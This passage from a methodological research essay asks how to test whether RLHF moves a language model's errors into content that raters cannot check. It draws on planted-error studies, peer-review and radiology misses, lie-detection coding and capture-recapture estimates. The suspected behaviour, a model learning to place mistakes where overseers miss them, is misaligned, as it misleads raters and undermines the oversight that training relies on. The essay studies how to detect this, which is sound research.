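Liability was crucial, as predicted, but verifiability had at best a minor effect on efficiency. Without liability, sellers often provided treatment that did not solve the problem. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not correct this, and reputation also made little difference.

Verifiability made it impossible by design for sellers to charge for a treatment the buyer had not received, so no data could have shown otherwise. The open question was whether it would also lead sellers to provide the right treatment, and mostly it did not. This is evidence against the general idea that people behave better wherever others can check them. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the buyers could verify only which treatment they got, not which one they needed. An undertreated buyer could also see that the problem remained but had already paid, whereas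 a rater who notices an error can lower the reward.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Athens that varied what taxi passengers appeared to know about the city and its fares. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. When passengers seemed not to know the fare system, drivers were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill. The type of cheating thus matched what the passenger seemed unable to check. How rich the passenger appeared to be had no apparent effect.

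Even here, something other than passengers' inability to check the fare could explain the result. In a later taxi experiment by Sutter and co-authors, some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare. They were about 13% more likely to pay more than the ride justified, although drivers could not tell from the remark whether they knew the correct fare. Drivers apparently also considered whether a passenger had a reason to object, and they may have expected fewer objections from newcomers to the city for reasons other than ignorance of the fare.

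## Planted errors and fresh raters

Most ratings take place in less controlled conditions than these experiments. An ordinary answer from a language model mixes dates, sums, quotations and explanations, and a researcher has to find out which of them raters can check. The model's own errors are a poor guide, because the researcher is trying to explain where they fall. Planted errors are a better guide, because the researcher inserts them deliberately, knows where each one is, and can count every one that raters miss, however often the model errs.

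### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical editors have used planted errors to test peer reviewers, the experts who judge papers before publication. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, studied 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent every reviewer the same three. They randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Not everyone replied, and according to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

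Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, missing about 71%. They found 2.71 in the second paper and 3.0 in the third, still missing about two-thirds. Training had only small effects. ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes changes in scientific publishing, reports that both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

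In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning participants to groups. They were particularly poor at noticing errors about the study's context. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. The reviewers who did not reject are the better comparison for raters who accept a wrong answer. A reviewer who has already found two fatal faults may not bother to list a third, so the number of unreported errors can be higher than the number the reviewer missed.

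People can also miss something that is easy to see. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small lumps called nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. When the researchers pointed it out afterwards, all 24 could see it.

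A high miss rate doesn't show that raters could not have detected the errors. A researcher would have to test whether raters still miss the errors when told what to look for or given more time.

### Testing people who review AI output

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who review research by AI systems. Researchers take a set of verified analyses and plant errors in some of them, such as a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into the training data. Reviewers then judge the faulty and clean analyses together. The clean ones are necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise seem to detect every error.

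Gan and Gan combine the two results in a standard index of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 can catch 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of correct work, or catch 79% while rejecting 20%. The miss rate falls from 50% to 21% even though the reviewer is no better at telling right from wrong. If raters are more suspicious of quotations than of sums, miss rates alone could make quotations look easy to check.

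Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty analyses and 100 clean ones, the standard error of this reviewer's d′ is about 0.25, so the reviewer's true hit rate at 5% false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Comparing several kinds of content requires a test of at least this size for each.

The results also depend on who plants the errors and how. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were too basic to separate good reviewers from bad, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting sentences. The best single system then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions. One was the removal of the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures. A study that asks raters to judge each claim as right or wrong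 would have no way to record a missing statement.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three faulty copies of each paper, with at most four errors per copy so that errors were about as sparse as in real papers. They also kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 missed 82% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers but about 20% of the numerical ones. In the machine-learning papers, it missed about 40% of the citation errors, perhaps because it had learned more of that literature. The same kind of content can therefore be much harder to check in one subject than in another.

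Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant, but they warn that the grades are not comparable between types of error. This is a serious problem for ranking kinds of content, because a researcher could make sums look hard to check by changing 1,000 to 1,001 and make quotations look easy to check by inventing absurd ones.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main objection to planted errors is that they may be unlike the errors a trained model makes. Venkat and Anjali (2026) provide direct evidence for this in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* They studied a system in which a language model answers questions about databases and automated checks decide whether to withhold each answer. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The checks withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers,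 depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself.

Even 43.7% overstates how well the checks work, because they also withheld 35.7% of correct answers. A real error therefore raised the chance of withholding an answer by only eight percentage points. Venkat and Anjali conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well a check detects real ones, and that researchers should report both figures. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) provides weaker evidence. A language model searching documents for planted corruptions found nine of twelve absurd insertions but only six of twelve claims whose meaning the researchers had reversed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

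RLHF may widen the difference because it favours errors that raters accept, and planted errors have not gone through this selection. Miss rates measured with planted errors are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

One reply is that a researcher who only wants to sort content into hard and easy doesn't need exact miss rates. Suppose raters miss 60% of planted errors in quotations and 20% of those in sums, but 80% and 30% of the model's own errors. The planted errors understate both rates but still rank quotations as harder. They would mislead the researcher only if raters missed a larger share of the model's errors in sums than in quotations, for instance because the model's wrong sums were much subtler than the planted ones.

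Researchers can also compare planted errors with natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by training them on artificial multiplication errors. For each of three models, the researchers collected 100 worked solutions with natural calculation errors. Between 95% and 99% of these errors also appeared among the roughly 100,000 artificial ones. This test is lenient because a set that large will include most of the possible slips in multiplication, whereas nobody could list all the ways to misread an engineer's report. Despite the close match, the training failed to make the models correct their own errors.

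A better remedy is to plant real errors from a model. The researcher collects wrong claims from an older model, confirms with a gold label that they are wrong, and inserts them into verified answers on the same subjects. The planted sums and quotations are then as subtly wrong as the older model's errors of those kinds tend to be. The newer model's errors may still be different, so the researcher should also check whether new raters miss more of them in the kinds of content classed as hard than in other kinds.

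### Checking as a search

How much a longer time limit should help depends on how long errors take to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search and borrows a formula that Bernard Koopman published in the 1940s. If an error is present, the probability that a rater finds it within V minutes is

P(found within V minutes) = 1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula assumes that a rater who has not yet found the error always has the same chance of finding it in the next minute.

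With κ = 6, a rater finds 1 − exp(−3/6), or about 39%, of errors in three minutes and 1 − exp(−10/6), or about 81%, in ten. The miss rate falls from 61% to 19%. A researcher can also calculate κ from the miss rate after V minutes, since κ = −V/ln(miss rate).

Testing raters at a second time limit can then show whether checking is slow or impossible. Suppose raters miss 61% of planted errors in three minutes, which gives κ = 6 and predicts that they will miss 19% in ten, but they actually miss 42%. This could happen if they can never find 40% of the errors, because they lack the source or the expertise, and find the others in 2.8 minutes on average. The three-minute result alone could not distinguish this case from one where checking is only slow and more time would let raters find most of the errors they missed.

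The formula fails if checking gets easier or harder as it goes on. Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, and that the checker decides in advance how long to spend. The best time to spend then depends on how common the checker believes errors to be. Suppose that κ is 6, that repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and that an error nobody catches wastes 600. A checker who correctly believes that 10% of drafts contain an error should spend about 14 minutes on each and will miss 10% of the errors. If only 2% of drafts contain one, the checker should spend about 4 minutes and will miss 51%, even though the errors are no harder to find.

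Lijo tested how the expected error rate affected an AI reviewer that compared drafts, each containing nine figures, with company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts. The result concerns one AI model with explicit instructions about costs, but people may well also check less when they expect fewer errors. If so, a test in which half the answers contain a planted error will make raters more vigilant than usual. Planted errors should be about as common as the errors in raters' ordinary work.

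### A complete design

A study of the concentration claim can combine planted errors, a stronger checker and two separate panels of raters.

1. The researchers write a rule that sorts claims into kinds, such as sums, dates, quotations and explanations of causes.
2. Panel A judges verified answers, some of which contain planted errors. Its members have the same time, tools and expertise as the raters whose judgements train the model. The researchers call a kind of content hard to check if the panel misses more than half of its errors and easy if the panel misses fewer than a quarter. They leave the rest out of the test.
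3. The model answers a set of new questions before training and again afterwards.
4. A stronger checker, such as an engineer with the full report and no time limit, gives every claim in those answers a gold label. The checker doesn't know which version of the model wrote an answer or how the researchers classified its claims.
5. Panel B, made up of new raters, judges the same answers under panel A's conditions. The researchers use its verdicts only to confirm that raters miss more of the model's own errors in the hard kinds.

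The classification satisfies the main conditions for a valid measure, because it covers correct claims as well as wrong ones and nobody used the errors from step 4 to make it. Suppose the stronger checker's counts give these error rates:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Easy to check | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

The test is the change in the hard kinds minus the change in the easy ones:

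(14 − 10) − (8 − 10) = 6 points.

This calculation cancels out anything that makes a kind of content equally difficult for both versions of the model. A result near or below zero would be evidence against the claim that training moves errors into content raters cannot check.

As with the rewarded and unrewarded tests of programs, the gap can widen even if training makes nothing worse. If the error rate fell from 10% to 9% in hard content and from 10% to 3% in easy content, the gap would also grow by 6 points, so researchers should report the two changes separately.

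With 500 claims in each of the four groups, chance would shift the result by up to about 5 points in 95% of samples, so a 6-point result would barely exceed that margin. With 2,000 in each, the margin is about 2.6 points. Errors in the same answer often occur together, so a real study would need more claims to reach these margins.

Unequal starting error rates also complicate the comparison. If the error rate is 20% in hard content and 5% in easy content, and training removes a fifth of the errors in both, the rates fall to 16% and 4%. The test then gives −4 − (−1) = −3 points, although the proportional effect was the same. Researchers can avoid this by choosing kinds of content that had similar error rates before training, or they can also report the ratios.

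Training might also improve sums more than quotations because sums are easier to learn. To allow for this, the researchers could train a third version of the model on gold labels instead of raters' verdicts. If its error rate fell from 10% to 9% in hard content and from 10% to 7% in easy content, the difference between the two drops would be 2 points. Only the other 4 of the 6 points would then be due to training on what raters accept.

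### Using natural errors by splitting the data

Planting errors takes a lot of work, and a researcher may already have thousands of ratings and gold labels for a model's own answers. Natural missed errors can also show which kinds of content are hard to check, as long as the researcher uses different errors to classify the content and to test the claim. With 1,000 questions and two groups of raters, the split could look like this:

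| | Questions 1–500 | Questions 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater group 1 | Classify kinds of content by miss rate | Not used |
| Rater group 2 | Not used | Measure miss rates again |

Before looking at any results, the researcher randomly splits the raters into two groups and the questions into two halves, one for each group. Suppose the true miss rate is 40% for errors in both quotations and sums, but by chance group 1 misses 48% of those in quotations and 32% of those in sums. The researcher therefore classes quotations as hard to check. On average, group 2 will miss 40% of both kinds in the other half of the questions, so the false difference disappears. If the true rates were 60% for quotations and 20% for sums, group 2's results would still show a large difference.

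The gold labels for questions 501–1,000 then give the error rates in hard and easy content. To compare these rates before and after training, the researcher should classify the content using only errors the model made before training. Otherwise quotations might count as hard only because training had made the model's false quotations more convincing.

Related questions should stay in the same half. When Venkat and Anjali fitted one version of their score to data, they kept all questions about a given database on the same side of each split. If a model misreads the inspection date in a report, the same wrong date may appear in its answers to several questions about that report. Splitting those answers between the halves would let one mistake influence both the classification and the test.

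Splitting the errors leaves fewer for each step. The standard error of a 40% miss rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 errors and 10 with 25. The researcher can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the analysis and averaging the two results. If different kinds of error are hard in each half, the classification is unreliable.

A researcher who has many kinds of content may prefer to check whether error rates rise more in kinds with higher miss rates, instead of dividing the kinds into hard and easy. Random noise in the miss rates would make this relation look weaker than it is. Gan and Gan face the same problem when they use one test of a reviewer's skill to predict the next. They suggest scoring two halves of the cases separately and using one half's score to correct for noise in the other's, a method called instrumental variables.

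### Errors nobody found

The stronger checker will miss some errors too. If it finds 75% of the errors in hard content, the true rates of 10% and 14% are measured as 7.5% and 10.5%, a rise of 3 points instead of 4. The distortion is greater if training makes errors more convincing to the checker as well. If the checker finds 75% of them before training but 55% afterwards, the measured rate rises only from 7.5% to 7.7%.

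Two checkers who work independently can estimate how many errors both have missed. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. George Pólya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* applies the idea to misprints.

Suppose one checker finds 30 errors, another finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second checker has found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second checker finds 60% of all errors, the 24 that this checker found must be 60% of the total, which makes the total 40. In general, with a and b errors found and c in common,

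estimated total = a × b / c = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the checkers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies the method to inspectors of manufactured goods and notes that it needs only the total counts, not a record of which items had the defects.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, stresses that Pólya's argument requires independent proofreaders. If the second checker reads the first one's notes, they will find more of the same errors and the estimate will be too low. If one checks only the sums and the other mainly the quotations, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

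Even independent checkers will underestimate the number of errors if some are hard for everyone to find. For example, a text might contain 20 obvious errors that each checker has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones that each checker has a 20% chance of finding.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each checker, on average | 18 | 4 | 22 |
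| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 20 | 28.5 |

The checkers find 27 different errors between them. The estimate for all errors together implies that only one or two remain, but 13 do. Nearly all the errors they have in common are obvious, which makes each checker look more thorough than they are. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) describes the same bias in surveys where some people are easier to reach than others. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns that two people searching for papers for a literature survey will both overrate their accuracy if some papers are much harder to find.

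As the table shows, estimating each kind of content separately reduces the bias if the obvious and subtle errors fall into different kinds. But the checkers would have less than one subtle error in common on average, and if they had none, the formula would divide by zero. Errors that neither checker can find don't affect the counts, so adding ten of them to the first example would still give 30, 24 and 18. Since such errors are most likely in content that is hard to check, the undercount will usually make errors look less concentrated there than they are.

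Researchers can get a second estimate by planting errors in the answers that the stronger checker examines. If the checker finds 80% of the planted errors in quotations and 36 natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is 36/0.8 = 45. Litvak suggests a similar correction for AI reviewers, but notes that it fails for types of error that no system can catch. The method also assumes that the checker finds natural errors as easily as planted ones. If natural errors are harder to find, this estimate will also be too low.

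## Content features coded without knowing where the errors are

Planted errors show which content raters find hard to check, but researchers need new judgements whenever the content or the conditions change. It would take less work to have coders or a computer program score each claim's verifiability from its content, without knowing where the errors are. Researchers would still have to show that the scores reflect what raters can check. Psychologists who study lying have long used this kind of coding.

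### Checkable details in alibis

In 2014 Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed the verifiability approach, a way to judge whether a suspect is lying. Liars want to give many details, because detailed accounts seem credible, but an investigator might check them. Liars can reduce that risk by giving details that nobody can check. In an example from *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, it is harder to check that a suspect was alone in her kitchen than that she was on the number 25 bus.

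Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated one of the original experiments with 72 people in the Netherlands. The liars stole and copied an exam, while the truth tellers spent 15 minutes on their usual campus activities. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done only ordinary things, after a warning that the interviewer would look for verifiable details. Two coders who didn't know which statements were true worked in two steps:

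1. They counted details about what the writer saw, did, heard, felt or smelt, and about places, times and the order of events.
2. They called a detail verifiable if it concerned something the writer did with an identifiable person or in front of one, or something that left a record, such as a card payment. Activities that the writer believed a security camera had captured also counted.

In a trial statement, for example, a participant described ordering a sandwich at a cafeteria counter. This detail was verifiable because the time and place would identify the employee. The coders' counts of verifiable details had an intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement.

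| Average per statement | Truth tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable details | 7.18 | 3.76 |
| Unverifiable details | 17.63 | 13.79 |

Truth tellers gave more verifiable details, as the approach predicts. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, less than half the 1.14 in the original experiment. With a difference of 0.50, a randomly chosen truth teller has about a 64% chance of giving more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, the difference grows when interviewers ask for details they can check.

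This result does not by itself show that falsehoods were concentrated among the unverifiable details, because truth tellers gave more details of both kinds. Based on the averages for the 38 truth tellers and 34 liars, the liars supplied about 32% of all the verifiable details and 41% of the unverifiable ones, so falsehoods may have been somewhat more common among the unverifiable details. The evidence is weak, since the two groups' proportions of verifiable details did not differ significantly, and the liars marked about a third of their own statements as true.

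Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, found that the pattern can depend on whether people expect their reports to be checked. They asked 410 people to write to a doctor about having COVID-19, though half had never had it. Without a warning about checking, 27% of the details in honest reports and 28% of those in invented ones were verifiable. With a warning, the figures were 48% and 18%. The liars gave about 2.3 verifiable details either way, but their total rose from 9 to 15, so they responded to the warning by adding details nobody could check.

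### What the coding leaves out

Coders in these studies judge whether someone could check a detail, but usually nobody tries. Verschuere and colleagues point out that participants probably realise that experimenters can't obtain camera footage or trace witnesses. Only 46% of their participants thought a check was likely. Ribatti and colleagues list the lack of factual verification as a limitation of their study. Neither team tested whether investigators would miss more false details among those coded as unverifiable, which researchers studying raters would need to know.

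The approach is also based on the liar's point of view. A guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, tells investigators to count the details that the interviewee thinks investigators can check, even if they can't. This makes sense for predicting what a liar will say, but less so for RLHF, because the reward depends on which errors the raters actually notice.

Research teams also apply different rules. Nahari (2023), in *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection*, notes that some researchers, but not others, count a detail as verifiable if the interviewee mentions an unnamed friend who was there, since an investigator could ask for the name. Agreement within a team doesn't settle differences between teams, so Nahari considers validity a bigger problem than reliability.

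Researchers also disagree about whether coding for verifiability is worth the effort. In the Dutch replication, the total number of details separated liars from truth tellers better than the number of verifiable details did (a difference of 0.80 standard deviations against 0.50), as it had in the original experiment. According to *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, however, the first study of the approach found that the quality of details was more useful than their quantity. Nahari adds that liars can easily defeat a simple count by supplying more detail once they learn that interviewers look for it.

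Even with blind coders, circular reasoning can return when a prediction fails. Verschuere and colleagues had expected liars to give more unverifiable details than truth tellers, but the liars gave fewer. Other researchers had suggested that the effect depends on how motivated a liar is to give a detailed account. Verschuere and colleagues warn that this explanation is circular unless researchers measure motivation separately, because researchers could otherwise call liars motivated whenever the prediction succeeded. They also tested a revised prediction, that liars give more unverifiable details than verifiable ones. The liars did, but this was just as true of the truth tellers, probably because the coding rule sets a stricter standard for "verifiable" than for "unverifiable".

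### Conspicuity in X-rays

Radiologists have a measure that comes closer to what a study of raters needs. In 1976 Harold Kundel and George Revesz, who studied why radiologists overlook lung nodules on chest X-rays, proposed a physical measure called conspicuity. Roughly,

conspicuity = contrast between the nodule and its surroundings / complexity of the surroundings.

Ribs and blood vessels make a nodule's surroundings more complex. Suppose a nodule has a contrast of 6 in arbitrary units. Against clear lung with a complexity of 2, its conspicuity is 3. If the same nodule lies where several vessels cross and the complexity is 6, its conspicuity is 1.

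Contrast and complexity are properties of the image, so a researcher can calculate them without knowing whether any radiologist found the nodule. The researcher can then compare them separately with radiologists' performance, which could show that they are useless as measures. Even a plausible physical property can be a poor guide to what people notice. For example, some radiologists overlooked the gorilla despite its size.

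A researcher can also measure the complexity of the surroundings at a spot with no nodule, and so estimate how well a nodule of a given contrast would stand out in any part of a healthy lung. Similarly, a correct claim can be easy or hard to verify.

A similar measure for text might count the numbers in a paragraph, on the theory that a wrong number is harder to spot among twenty than on its own. Researchers could compute this count for any answer. To test the theory, they could plant errors of the same size in paragraphs with many numbers and in paragraphs with few, then compare how often raters miss them.

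### Labels for the output of language models

Researchers studying language models have recently labelled text as checkable in several ways. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rated misleading news articles written by language models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled single claims from chatbots' answers to questions in Japanese. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) built Claimify, which uses a language model to extract the verifiable claims from an answer.

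| | What gets the label | Who or what assigns it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whole articles, on five scales from 1 to 5 | Two of the researchers for 100 articles; OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the full set of 5,880 | α of at least 0.667 between GPT-5.2 and each person |
| Niwa and colleagues | 1,913 claims | Three professional annotators | The original labels and those of two new annotators all matched on 94% of 50 claims |
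| Metropolitansky and Larson | Sentences from 396 chatbot answers | OpenAI's GPT-4o; three people labelled 6,490 sentences for comparison | α of 0.72 between people, up from 0.44 in their first practice round; Claimify matched their labels on 91.8% of sentences |

Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers treat 0.8 as reliable and 0.667 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

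### Checkability and the cost of checking

Two of the five scales in VEX-Bench concern verification. *Checkability* runs from pure opinion (1) to text full of specific claims that could turn out to be false (5). *Verification cost* runs from articles that someone could debunk in under a minute (1), through those that need hours of research (3), to those with several claims that need an expert to check, some of which may be impossible to verify (5). The annotators scored both from the text alone, without searching for anything.

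A text can score high on checkability even if a rater can't check it. The chief engineer's remark about the eastern gate is specific and could be false, so an article full of such remarks would score 5, even though a rater without the report couldn't check any of them. The verification cost scale comes closer to measuring whether a rater can check the text. The overall VEX score doesn't measure this well, because it averages the two scales with three others, including potential harm. An article therefore scores higher both for being checkable and for taking more effort to check.

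Huang and colleagues compared the verification-cost scores with the results of an AI agent that checked the articles by searching the web. When they averaged the results over models and methods of generating articles, higher scores went with a larger share of claims that the agent could not settle. This comparison tests the scores because the agent's results could have contradicted them.

The scores were a poorer guide to what the agent spent. Invented articles from a method based on persuasive prompts had the highest average verification cost, equivalent to 79 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the agent spent an average of 17.4 US cents checking each article from that method, slightly less than the 17.9 cents it averaged overall. It spent the most, 23.0 cents, on articles from another method, whose invented articles scored only 55. The agent may have given up quickly on claims it could not settle.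 Raters can also give up quickly, so the time they spend is an uncertain guide to difficulty.

Scales with similar names can measure different things. Huang and colleagues compared their scores with those from JailNewsBench, an earlier set of ratings for generated fake news, and found that its "verifiability" scale correlated only weakly with either checkability or verification cost. JailNewsBench rates an article by the claim that is hardest to verify, whereas verification cost reflects the effort of checking every claim. An article with one claim that is impossible to verify and twenty that are easy could therefore rank very differently on the two scales.

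Huang and colleagues did not test whether people miss more errors in articles that take a lot of work to verify. The link is plausible but still needs a test with human raters, as does code complexity in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### Claims that have no verdict

Niwa and colleagues took their claims from the answers of eleven language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. For each claim, the annotators read up to ten web pages from sources that the researchers had approved in advance, then chose a label:

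| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the claim is correct | 48.6% |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that it is wrong | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | It states a fact, but the pages don't settle it | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable | It is not the sort of statement that evidence could settle | 9.1% |

Unevaluable claims include value judgements, hypothetical statements, a chatbot's remarks about its own limits, and vague comparisons such as "a large budget". If the answer gives the size of the budget, the claim becomes evaluable. The annotators labelled claims as unevaluable in the same pass in which they judged truth, so they weren't blind to the errors, but the rule depends on the type of statement, not on whether it is true.

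"Unevaluable" can't replace "unverifiable" in the concentration claim. Statements that are neither true nor false cannot be errors, so the error rate among them is zero by definition. Labelling claims unverifiable because raters missed their errors makes the rate 100%, also by definition, so neither rate is evidence about the model.

"Not enough information" looks more promising because these claims may be wrong, but nobody knows how many are. Of the 1,179 claims with a verdict, 250 (21%) were wrong. With the 559 unsettled claims included, the error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 47%.

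A claim can also end up in this group because it is false. The annotators' instructions give the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency has *not* announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the pages mentions such an announcement, the annotators label the claim as supported. The false claim that the agency *has* announced it could easily be labeled "not enough information", since few web pages list the announcements an agency never made.

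The evidence that people or models receive also affects how well they judge claims. Niwa and colleagues had six language models judge the claims that were supported, refuted or unsettled. When the models received the passage that the annotators had used, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. When they had to find it among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The claims were the same, so a label attached to the claim alone could not have predicted the change. Niwa and colleagues did not test whether raters without these pages would miss more errors in any of the groups.

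The labels cost about $7.50 per claim, for three annotators who each spent three minutes on it. At that price, a before-and-after comparison with 2,000 claims in each of four groups would cost $60,000. If only 62% of claims received a verdict, as in this dataset, getting 8,000 verdicts would mean labeling about 13,000 claims and would cost about $97,000. Leaving out the unsettled claims might also remove much of the content that raters find hardest to check.

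### Filters for verifiable statements

Claimify first has a language model decide whether each sentence contains anything verifiable and remove any unverifiable parts. For instance, the model should drop "iconic" from "the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and keep the numbers. Claimify then discards sentences whose meaning remains ambiguous in context and splits the others into separate claims.

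Metropolitansky and Larson define a verifiable statement as one that evidence could objectively show to be true or false. They do not specify who would check the statement, how long it would take or what tools they would have. Researchers can use this definition to decide which statements belong in a study of errors, but not to separate the statements raters can check from the ones they can't. For example, the chief engineer's remark and a sum that anyone could do on a calculator would both count as verifiable.

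The choice of filter still affects the error rates. People judged that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim, so keeping every sentence would be the right decision 63% of the time. Two of the systems that Metropolitansky and Larson compared with Claimify did little better, at 63.7% and 65.0%. Another, VeriScore, rarely kept an unverifiable sentence but discarded about a third of the factual ones. If discarded sentences are wrong more often than the rest, perhaps because they are vague, a strict filter will make the model look more accurate than it is. Claimify's removal of ambiguous sentences could have the same effect, since a rater may also struggle to check a sentence with two meanings.

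Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether Claimify agrees with people about which sentences contain factual claims. They did not test whether raters miss errors more often in some of those claims than in others.

### Labels that reflect how a dataset was built

Researchers construct the "not enough information" examples in some datasets so that they can train a program to recognise insufficient evidence. They can pair a claim with a placeholder for missing evidence, a passage on an unrelated subject, or a passage on the right subject that doesn't settle the question. All of these pairs get the same label.

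Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained programs on scientific claims, changing only how the training examples of insufficient evidence were made. A program trained with placeholders recognised every new placeholder, but it never chose "not enough information" when evidence on the right subject was inconclusive. The result was the same for three language models, with five training runs each.

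Two people checked that the evidence in the harder examples really was insufficient. The trained program recognised none of the 54 confirmed examples in the final test, usually labelling the claim as supported, because it had learned to detect the placeholder. Training with unrelated passages raised the share it recognised to only 22%, probably because the program had learned to detect a change of subject. Training with a mixture of all five kinds of example the researchers had made raised it to 92%.

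A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the confirmed examples before any such training, partly because it used the label too often. Training on a badly constructed label, using placeholders alone, reduced this to 1%.

Labels can also be wrong when the method for constructing them looks sensible. The two annotators checked 250 claim-passage pairs that a rule had selected as related but insufficient evidence, and rejected 10.8% of them. In some of the rejected pairs, the passage did settle the claim.

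Qiu and colleagues studied programs rather than human raters, but a measure of verifiability could fail in the same way. Suppose researchers make claims uncheckable by giving raters a blank page instead of the source. The blank page might make raters suspicious, so they reject many of the errors. If the same raters were given a long report that never mentions the disputed point, they might feel reassured and accept most of the errors. They would be equally unable to check the claims in both cases, yet their miss rates would differ. Researchers would therefore need to test any such measure with more than one way of making claims uncheckable.

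## Looking back at errors that were missed

Planted errors and advance coding both take preparation. Often nobody has prepared, and the only evidence is a list of answers that raters approved and someone later found to be wrong. One can show each error to an expert and ask whether the rater could have caught it. Breast-screening programmes have asked radiologists this kind of question for decades, and the answer depends heavily on what the expert knows beforehand.

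### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that comes to light after a screening X-ray, or mammogram, that seemed normal and before the next one is due. Reviewers go back to the earlier mammogram to see whether the cancer was already visible. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, describe the usual verdicts:

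- *True interval:* the cancer is visible on the mammogram from the time of diagnosis but not on the earlier one.
- *Occult:* the cancer is visible on neither.
- *Minimal signs:* the earlier mammogram shows something, but too little to justify further tests.
- *Missed:* the cancer was visible, and the radiologists overlooked or misread it.

Reviewers classify about 20–25% of interval cancers as missed, meaning that the first radiologists could have caught them. This sense of "missed" is narrower than the one in "missed error", which covers everything a rater wrongly accepted.

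Blinded reviewers see the earlier mammograms mixed with normal ones and don't know which women later had cancer. Informed reviewers know, and may also have the later images that show where the cancer was. Several studies have compared the two methods.

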